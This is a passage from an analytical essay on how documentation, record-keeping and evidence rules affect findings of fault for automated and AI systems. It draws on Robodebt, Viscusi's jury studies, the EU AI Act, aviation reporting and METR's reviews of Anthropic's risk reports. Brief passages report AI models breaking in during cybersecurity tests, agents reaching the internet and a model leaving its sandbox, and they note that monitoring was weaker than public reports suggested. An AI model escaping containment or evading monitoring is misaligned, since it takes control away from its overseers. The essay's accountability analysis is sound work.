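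### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best example of an official finding that changed when documents emerged. The government used this automated system from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. If the two differed and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the system divided the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

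Entitlement to benefits depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight, so the averages were often wrong. In an invented example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She truthfully reports no income for the other 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat her as having concealed $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If that income would have cancelled her benefit, it would issue a debt of 13 × $500, or $6,500, although she owed nothing.

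Officials had used averaging before, but staff did more checking. Robodebt removed most of that checking and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes years after they had thrown away their payslips. By late 2016 the agency was sending about 20,000 notices a week. In all, the government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people.

### What the government had been told

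Several warnings about the law reached the government while few people outside could see them.

| Date | What reached officials | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging did not fit the legislation | Nothing |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | Nothing; the ruling went only to the parties |
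| August 2018 | A law firm's draft opinion was also unfavourable, and the department never had it finalised | Nothing |
| November 2019 | The government conceded a test case in the Federal Court | The concession |

The government stopped relying on averaging alone that month and later promised refunds. In November 2020 it settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds.

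Justice Bernard Murphy approved that settlement in June 2021. He called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" and thought it should have been obvious to senior officials and ministers that many welfare recipients do not earn a steady income. For a company, this would be called constructive knowledge. But he saw little in the material before him to show that the officials and ministers had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and he recalled a saying that one should usually choose a "stuff-up", even a massive one, over a conspiracy.

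His inference was sensible given the evidence he had. A judge approving a settlement decides whether it is fair to the claimants without holding a trial, so nobody had cross-examined the officials who designed the scheme. The saying is also usually right, because large organisations blunder far more often than they conspire. But it covers only blunders and conspiracies, and officials can knowingly deploy something they have been told is unlawful without conspiring with anybody.

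### The Royal Commission and what followed

A Royal Commission is a public inquiry that can compel documents and question witnesses under oath. The Australian government set one up for Robodebt in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. It traced the 2014 legal advice and the 2015 Cabinet proposal, which indicated that no new legislation was needed. In her July 2023 report, Holmes described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

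The report also found fault with named people, to different degrees. Holmes found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible for the scheme, knew that the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Campbell had blamed an oversight, which Holmes did not believe of someone so experienced. Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had earlier received advice that the law might need to change. Holmes found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why that advice had disappeared. This finding is closer to a failure to inquire than to the actual knowledge found in Campbell's case, and Morrison rejects it.

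Both concern the legal basis of the scheme. An investigator would need further evidence to show that someone who knew a proposal misled Cabinet also knew that hundreds of thousands of people would receive false debts. Here the two kinds of knowledge are fairly close, because the legal and practical objections both arose from the fact that averaging does not show what a person earned in a given fortnight.

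The new evidence also led the claimants to go back to court to challenge the first settlement and allege *misfeasance in public office*, a tort that requires officials to have known that they were exceeding their powers and would cause harm, or to have been recklessly indifferent to both. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, more than four times the original compensation. The agreement is good evidence that both sides thought the new evidence had made the claim much stronger, but no court ruled on the allegation of misfeasance.

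Findings against individuals have come more slowly. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Holmes had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. The anti-corruption commission's inspector then found that its head had not properly withdrawn from that decision despite a conflict of interest. The commission opened an investigation in February 2025, but neither the referrals nor the investigation is a finding of corruption.

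### Whether Robodebt counts as an AI case

The AI Incident Database includes Robodebt, but the system only matched records and did arithmetic, without learning from data. The EU's AI Act would probably not cover it, because the Act excludes systems that simply carry out rules written by people.

Robodebt is a poor guide to foreseeability in modern AI because its software did what its designers intended, and the flaw was visible on paper before the first notice went out. Nobody could claim that the software was opaque or had behaved unexpectedly. If the government had used a neural network to estimate fortnightly income, officials could have cited its high average accuracy, and the lawyers of 2014 would have had a harder time explaining what was wrong.

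It is a much better guide to how organisations handle warnings. The unfavourable advice, the draft nobody finalised and the ruling nobody appealed could have occurred in the same way with a learning system. An investigator in 2021 who knew about the notices, the error and the government's apology, but not the internal advice, would probably have agreed with Justice Murphy.

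## How documentation affects the finding of fault

The 2014 legal advice on Robodebt existed only because officials had asked lawyers to check the scheme. A careful department would also have asked for advice, yet that advice became some of the best evidence against the people who received it.

Any written risk assessment can count for or against the organization that wrote it. Suppose the hypothetical hospital keeps a *risk register*, a running list of known dangers, each with an owner and a planned response. In an entry dated 3 March, the hospital records that the triage model may miss heart attacks in patients over 80, that a miss could be fatal, and that the head of the emergency department will have a nurse check every such patient. If the nurses made the checks and a patient died anyway, the entry is good evidence of reasonable care. If nobody arranged the checks, the same entry shows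 that the hospital understood the danger and had a workable precaution, which is most of what an investigator needs to establish knowing deployment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this double effect. It argues that the expected harm from misalignment in the company's models is low, but its limitations section includes the possibility that the models have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes. An honest assessor lists such doubts. If hidden capabilities later caused harm, the section would also prove that Anthropic had considered the possibility by August 2026. That would be weak evidence of recklessness, because knowing that something is possible is very different from knowing that it is likely.

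### What each record can date and attribute

To judge fault, an investigator needs records that show who knew what, and when. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving both technical records, such as logs of an agent's actions and changes to its permissions, and organisational ones, such as lists of accepted risks and records of how a launch gained approval. The organisational records are much more useful for grading fault, because the technical ones mostly show what happened.

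| Record | What it dates | Whose knowledge it can show | What it often leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | When the failure became visible | The testers and anyone who received the report | Whether a decision-maker understood them |
| Risk register | When somebody listed the risk and changed its rating | The named owner of the risk | Whether the planned precaution happened |
| System card | When the developer disclosed a limitation | The developer's | Whether the deployer read it |
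| Launch approval | The decision to release | The people who signed | What they had read before signing |
| Activity log | Each action the system took | Nobody's, unless it also records who viewed it | Why people had set the system up that way |
| Complaint file | When each warning arrived | Whoever answered or closed the complaint | Whether anyone saw a pattern |

A *system card* is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and known weaknesses. If the developer disclosed in the triage model's card that nobody had tested the model on patients over 80, the disclosure would protect the developer from a charge of concealment and give notice to every hospital that received the card. The developer would also be admitting that it knew of the gap and sold the model anyway.

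Complaint files matter because automatic monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. A hospital whose logs contain no alarms may still have many letters of complaint from patients' families.

Activity logs can correct even a company's own account of an incident. Anthropic's July review of its cybersecurity tests dated the earliest break-in by its models to April. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic staff gathering transcripts for METR found a batch that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and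 found no other case as serious. The first known failure was therefore three months earlier than the July review had found, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone had read the January transcript, and so known about the failure, before August.

An investigator should also ask for the edit history of any editable document. For example, if the entries on elderly patients in a hospital's risk register all date from the week after the first death, they prove only that the hospital understood the problem by then.

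### The triage hospitals without their records

In the hospital example, four versions of the records supported findings of accident, negligence, recklessness and intent respectively. If someone deleted the records in each version, the findings would change, even though the patients would still have died and the model would still miss heart attacks.

| What really happened | Finding with the records | Likely finding without them | What might still reveal the truth |
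|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital tested carefully and found nothing | Accident | Accident or negligence | A rerun of the test on the original version |
| The hospital never tested | Negligence | Negligence | The published paper |
| Managers read a failed test and launched | Recklessness | Negligence | The analyst's testimony, invoices for the test |
| Managers set the cutoff to exclude patients | Intent | Negligence | The cutoff itself, still in the software |

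Without records, the findings cluster around negligence. The careful hospital loses its best defence, the two worst hospitals benefit greatly, and the hospital that never tested is barely affected. A rule that lets organisations decide which records to keep therefore favours those whose records would be most damaging.

Software settings can show part of what happened even when documents are missing. An investigator could see that somebody raised the cutoff in March and that admissions of elderly patients then fell. Without the memo, though, a technician's mistake would also explain the change.

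### Viscusi's mock jurors

Companies have long complained that juries punish them for writing about risk at all. Their main evidence is an experiment that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), with two recent verdicts in mind. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered GM to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fuel fire in a Chevrolet Malibu. Another jury had awarded $250 million against Chrysler over the death of six-year-old Sergio Jimenez, who was thrown from a minivan when its rear door opened. In both trials the plaintiffs used the company's own comparison of costs and risks against it. Chrysler had estimated that a stronger latch would cost $100,000 for tooling plus 50 cents a vehicle.

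Viscusi gave 489 people eligible for jury service a story about a carmaker whose cars had a dangerous electrical system. A safer design would have cost $40 million, or $400 a vehicle, and prevented ten expected deaths, so each life saved would have cost $4 million. The company kept the old design. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since changed the design for later cars. Each participant read one version of the story, received standard instructions on punitive damages, and decided whether to award them and, if so, how much.

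The versions differed in what the company had done before its decision. Viscusi tested two more versions in a follow-up study with 206 more people.

| What the company did | Share who favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Compared costs and benefits, valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Compared them using the regulator's value of $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
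| A staff engineer did an analysis, which the company never used (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Did an analysis and explained how earlier ones had made its cars safer (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the government's method fared worst. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million figure acted as an anchor, because jurors who wanted to make the company care more about safety had to name a sum well above the value it already used.

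The experiment is good evidence that an analysis raises the amount of punishment, but much weaker evidence that it affects the finding of fault, because most participants wanted punitive damages whatever the company had done. The first column matters more to an investigator who cares about the degree of fault rather than the size of the award, and its values vary little.

The stories also differed in what the company knew. The company with no analysis "thought there might be some risk" but did not believe that it was significant. A company that had calculated the cost of saving ten lives knew that keeping the old design would mean ten deaths. Participants may have been punishing that knowledge, which counts toward recklessness under the definitions, rather than the act of writing it down. To separate the two, Viscusi would have needed a story about a company that knew about the ten deaths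 but had done no analysis.

The company also probably made the wrong choice. At $3 million a life, saving ten lives is worth $30 million, less than the redesign cost. But Viscusi himself puts the value of a life in the economic literature of the time at about $7 million, which raises the benefit to $70 million. On that figure the company should have changed the design, and a juror who wanted to punish it may have been right. GM's Malibu memo had the same problem, since it valued a life at roughly a thirty-fifth of Viscusi's figure. By his calculation, moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car and brought a benefit of about $77.

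In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun replied that Viscusi's result should surprise nobody after the Pinto controversy, and repeated the popular account that Ford rejected an $11 repair because of a cost-benefit analysis. Schwartz had rebutted that account nine years earlier. If a scholar of juries remembered the case that way, many of Viscusi's participants probably did too, and some may have punished the company in the story for what they believed Ford had done.

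Later work suggests that the problem is partly due to who decides the case. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than mock jurors and were less inclined to demand zero risk. Viscusi (2002) also reports that mock jurors would not or could not follow model instructions for setting awards. In real courts, judges can correct jurors' awards. The trial judge cut the GM award to about $1.1 billion, and a federal appeals court threw out the punitive damages against Chrysler in 2001. These corrections help companies that can afford to appeal, but do little for those that settle because they fear the jury.

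### Why a company might write less

A company lawyer who read Viscusi's results could reasonably advise engineers to stop comparing costs and risks on paper. Viscusi believes that carmakers did stop, and that GM's list of forbidden words was a response to earlier verdicts. As evidence, he points out that the 315-page report on the ignition switch mentions no safety study of the switch or of anything else. That fits his theory, but it could also be because GM had never been good at studying safety, or because its lawyers held the studies.

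Constructive knowledge and wilful blindness both make it harder for a company to escape fault by keeping no records, but each leaves a gap. Constructive knowledge stops ignorance from being a complete defence, but it usually supports only a finding of negligence. A company that would have been found reckless if it had recorded a result may therefore avoid punitive damages by never checking. Wilful blindness closes part of this gap, but only if the company deliberately avoided learning the result.

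American courts also punish parties that destroy evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it expects a lawsuit. If it fails to do so and the lost records cannot be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair any harm to the other side. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party, only if it *intended* to deprive its opponent of the evidence. A hospital that deletes a failed test the day after the families' lawyer writes is in serious trouble, but it probably would not be if it had deleted the test a year earlier under a routine schedule. The rule does not cover a test report that nobody wrote. It also does not penalise a party merely for saying it has no data, as Tesla did in the Key Largo case, if the data turns up elsewhere.

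Legal duties to create and keep records are the only response that addresses the absence of records. They also make missing records stronger evidence of carelessness. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 200 of 1,000 companies were careless. If companies can choose which records to keep, test results might be missing at 70% of the careless companies and 50% of the careful ones. Finding them missing then raises the chance that a company was careless only from 20% to 26%, because many careful companies also discarded theirs. If the law requires companies to keep the results, they might be missing at 30% of careless companies and 3% of careful ones, and the chance rises to 71%.

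Viscusi would rather reward companies for putting their risk analyses in writing. He proposes a *safe harbour* that would bar plaintiffs from introducing an analysis as evidence if it followed federal methods, used the government's current value of a life, and found the safety feature not worth its cost. The company could still use the analysis in its own defence. If the analysis favoured the feature and the company rejected it anyway, the company would have no protection.

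For cars this is a sensible trade, though it lets the company choose whether the jury hears about a document that the other side is not allowed to mention. It would be hard to apply to advanced AI, because a safe harbour needs an accepted method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled way exists to measure whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, so a developer could pick whichever method gave a low risk estimate. A safe harbour would work better for the triage model, whose developer can count missed heart attacks in old patient records.

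### European duties to keep and disclose records

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the system's design and risk management and include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Investigators can get from these reports the dates and names that are often missing. The developer must keep the documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market.

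The system must also record events automatically. Developers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is short, because a failure can surface later than that. The rule doesn't apply to Anthropic's tests, but if Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after six months, the record of the January break-in would have been gone in July, a month before anyone discovered the break-in.

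Other laws discourage keeping logs for long. A triage model's logs contain patients' medical details, and the Deutsche Wohnen fine was mainly for keeping personal data too long. A cautious hospital could therefore delete its logs as soon as the six-month minimum ends. Keeping the model's version, score and settings for years but deleting names sooner would help, although Sidhu and colleagues warn that people can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed.

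These duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of general-purpose models must already document their models for the AI Office, and the voluntary code calls for keeping old versions of that documentation for 10 years after release.

The Product Liability Directive gives injured people a way to obtain such records. Someone who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask a national court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The rules on proof then favour the claimant in several situations:

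- If the manufacturer does not disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. A recital adds that this includes a product without the logging function that the law requires.
- It also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.
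- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Suppose a patient's daughter shows that the triage model gave her father a low score an hour before his heart attack. That probably makes her claim plausible, and the court could order the developer to produce its tests on elderly patients. If the developer refuses, the model is presumed defective and she no longer has to prove the defect. This presumption doesn't establish what the developer knew, because it does not concern fault. An investigator who reads "presumed defective" in a judgment should find out why the developer didn't produce the documents.

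The two laws' time limits don't match for logs. A claimant has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the responsible company, but a developer could delete the log of her father's visit after six months and still meet the AI Act's minimum. A court cannot order disclosure of a deleted log, so she would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. The 10-year rule for technical documentation is a better match, since the Directive normally ends liability 10 years after the product goes on the market.

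### Privilege and later repairs

Investigators may be unable to obtain even a complete file, because *attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer that seek or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court applied the privilege to what a company's ordinary employees tell its lawyers, but held that it doesn't protect the underlying facts. If the hospital's analyst emails the failed test to a lawyer for advice, the email may be privileged, but the families' lawyer can still ask the analyst about the test result under oath.

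A separate *work-product* doctrine protects documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. Companies often hire investigators through a law firm to get this protection, but this does not always work. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. An AI developer that routinely investigates every serious failure could face the same ruling. This gives a slight advantage to companies that investigate only when they expect to be sued.

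Clients can choose whether to disclose privileged legal advice, and careful companies consult lawyers too, so withholding that advice is weak evidence of guilt. But a company usually can't rely on part of its legal advice to prove that it took care and withhold the rest. Privilege is narrower under EU law. In competition cases, the EU's top court has refused to protect advice from in-house lawyers, and the Commission could try to apply the same rule when it investigates AI developers.

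A company might also fear that fixing a system would look like an admission of fault. If a measure taken after an injury would have made that injury less likely, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the injured person from using it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. The judge may admit it for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

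Suppose a patient dies in March, the hospital orders nurse checks in April, and another patient dies in May because a nurse skipped one. The March patient's family cannot use the April order to prove negligence, unless the hospital claims that nurse checks were impossible. The May patient's family can, because the order came before that death and proves that the hospital knew of the danger by April. AI systems often harm many people over several months, so the same update can be usable as proof of negligence by people harmed after it but not by those harmed before it.

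The rule protects the repair but not necessarily the analysis that led to it. Several federal appeal courts have admitted reports that companies wrote after an accident, reasoning that studying a problem is not the same as fixing it. A company therefore has better protection if it repairs its system without explaining why, which makes the failure harder to understand later. California's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability. The Raine family's claims against OpenAI include strict liability, so they may be able to use the safeguards it added after their son's death as evidence.

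Rule 407 binds federal courts, not investigators, so it does not stop an investigator from relying on the changes Uber made to its brakes after the Tempe crash. But those changes are poor evidence that anyone at Uber knew beforehand that they were needed.

### Protected reporting in aviation

US aviation has a more direct remedy for the fear of writing things down. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules. NASA removes names before sharing a report, and the FAA may not use the report to punish its author, except for information about accidents or crimes.

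The reporter also gets something in return. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace, files a report within 10 days, and the FAA later learns of the violation from radar. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of competence; and
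- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

A pilot who chose to cut through the airspace to save fuel would get no waiver. NASA does not have to decide whether a violation was deliberate. The FAA considers that question only if it discovers the violation independently and the pilot produces the receipt for the report. European aviation law also protects people who report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk". This exception covers both intent and something close to recklessness. It would suit AI better than the word "deliberate", since every launch is deliberate in some sense.

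To see whether the idea would carry over, suppose nurses at each of the four hospitals catch a missed heart attack before anyone is hurt. The careful hospital could report safely, but it had little to fear anyway. The hospital that never tested would gain real protection, and its report might save patients elsewhere. The hospitals that other people most need to hear about are the one that ignored a failed test and the one that set its cutoff to exclude patients, but neither would get immunity, so neither would have a new reason to report.

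Protecting individuals would partly solve this. The analyst who ran the failed test did not decide to launch the model, and could report the result without sharing in the managers' recklessness. This is closer to aviation, where reporters are mostly individuals whose own licences are at stake. At OpenAI, the team that saw agents reach the internet in late May could have filed such a report weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. The report would have helped only if it had reached the people who ran the tests.

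Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI than in aviation. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so one pilot's story is easy to hide among them. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a report that an unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted messages would point to one of a few teams. AI also has fewer fixed rules than aviation, which makes an inadvertent violation harder to define. A trial could begin with the many hospitals and other deployers, and with near misses, which aviation's scheme already favours by excluding accidents. Injured people should keep their right to sue, as they do in aviation, where the waiver covers only the FAA's penalties.

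### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Some developers now let outsiders read records that the public cannot see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed the internal version of Anthropic's August report. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

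That last finding matters most for a future investigation. Someone who relied only on the public report to establish what Anthropic knew in August 2026 would conclude that it had good reason to trust its monitoring, but the internal version contained reasons to trust it less. Investigators should therefore use the internal document to judge what a company knew and the public one to judge what it told everyone else.

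Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Allowing a critical finding to be published counts in Anthropic's favour. But the reviewers relied solely on the internal report, so they could not check whether it left out anything important.

Anthropic redacted much more from a later assessment. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential material that might help rival developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers cannot check it. METR did publish a table describing the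 important evidence it could and could not discuss, which a regulator with the power to demand documents could use as a list of what to request.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, which also differed on this subject. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

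The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out the doubt, which would matter if the speed of research later contributed to an accident. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The private version would be better evidence than the public one that the company had seen how close it was.

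Publishing everything might not have made the document more candid. Anthropic's staff wrote the more uncertain version for readers who could not pass it on. If they had expected competitors, journalists and plaintiffs to read both versions, they might have written both as carefully as the public one. Giving an independent reviewer confidential access preserves more of what the company really thought, but the public then has to rely on the reviewer's judgment, which is why Cotra objects to settling safety questions this way.

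### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside review depends on employees who feel free to write frankly and to talk to the reviewer. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to an Associated Press report that ABC News published as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company investigated and concluded that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the three had done.

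The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to examine the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems, and the three wrote in a letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

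Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can raise a serious safety concern and break a confidentiality rule in the same message, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. The messages to METR, the text of the policy, and OpenAI's treatment of other employees who broke it would help settle the matter. Until someone outside the company has examined them, an investigator shouldn't treat the dismissals as evidence that OpenAI was hiding a danger or that the researchers were careless with secrets.

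The effect on their colleagues depends less on who is right. The three said they feared that communications about their dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. An engineer who knows that three people lost their jobs over sensitive information, but not which messages led to it, has a reason to phone a colleague instead of writing. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing anyone's case by publishing examples of a message to an outside evaluator that it would permit and one that it would forbid.

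California's SB 53 protects only certain safety staff at frontier developers, and only when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover reports to independent evaluators such as METR, so an employee who took the same warning to METR would need some other protection.

If OpenAI's staff became afraid to put warnings in writing, investigators should also read the company's later files differently. A file with no warnings modestly lowers the chance that managers ignored one when staff write freely, but it is much weaker evidence if staff have stopped writing warnings down. An investigator looking into a 2027 launch could test for this by counting written safety objections in the months before and after 9 October 2026, and by asking people who stopped writing them whether they still had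 concerns.
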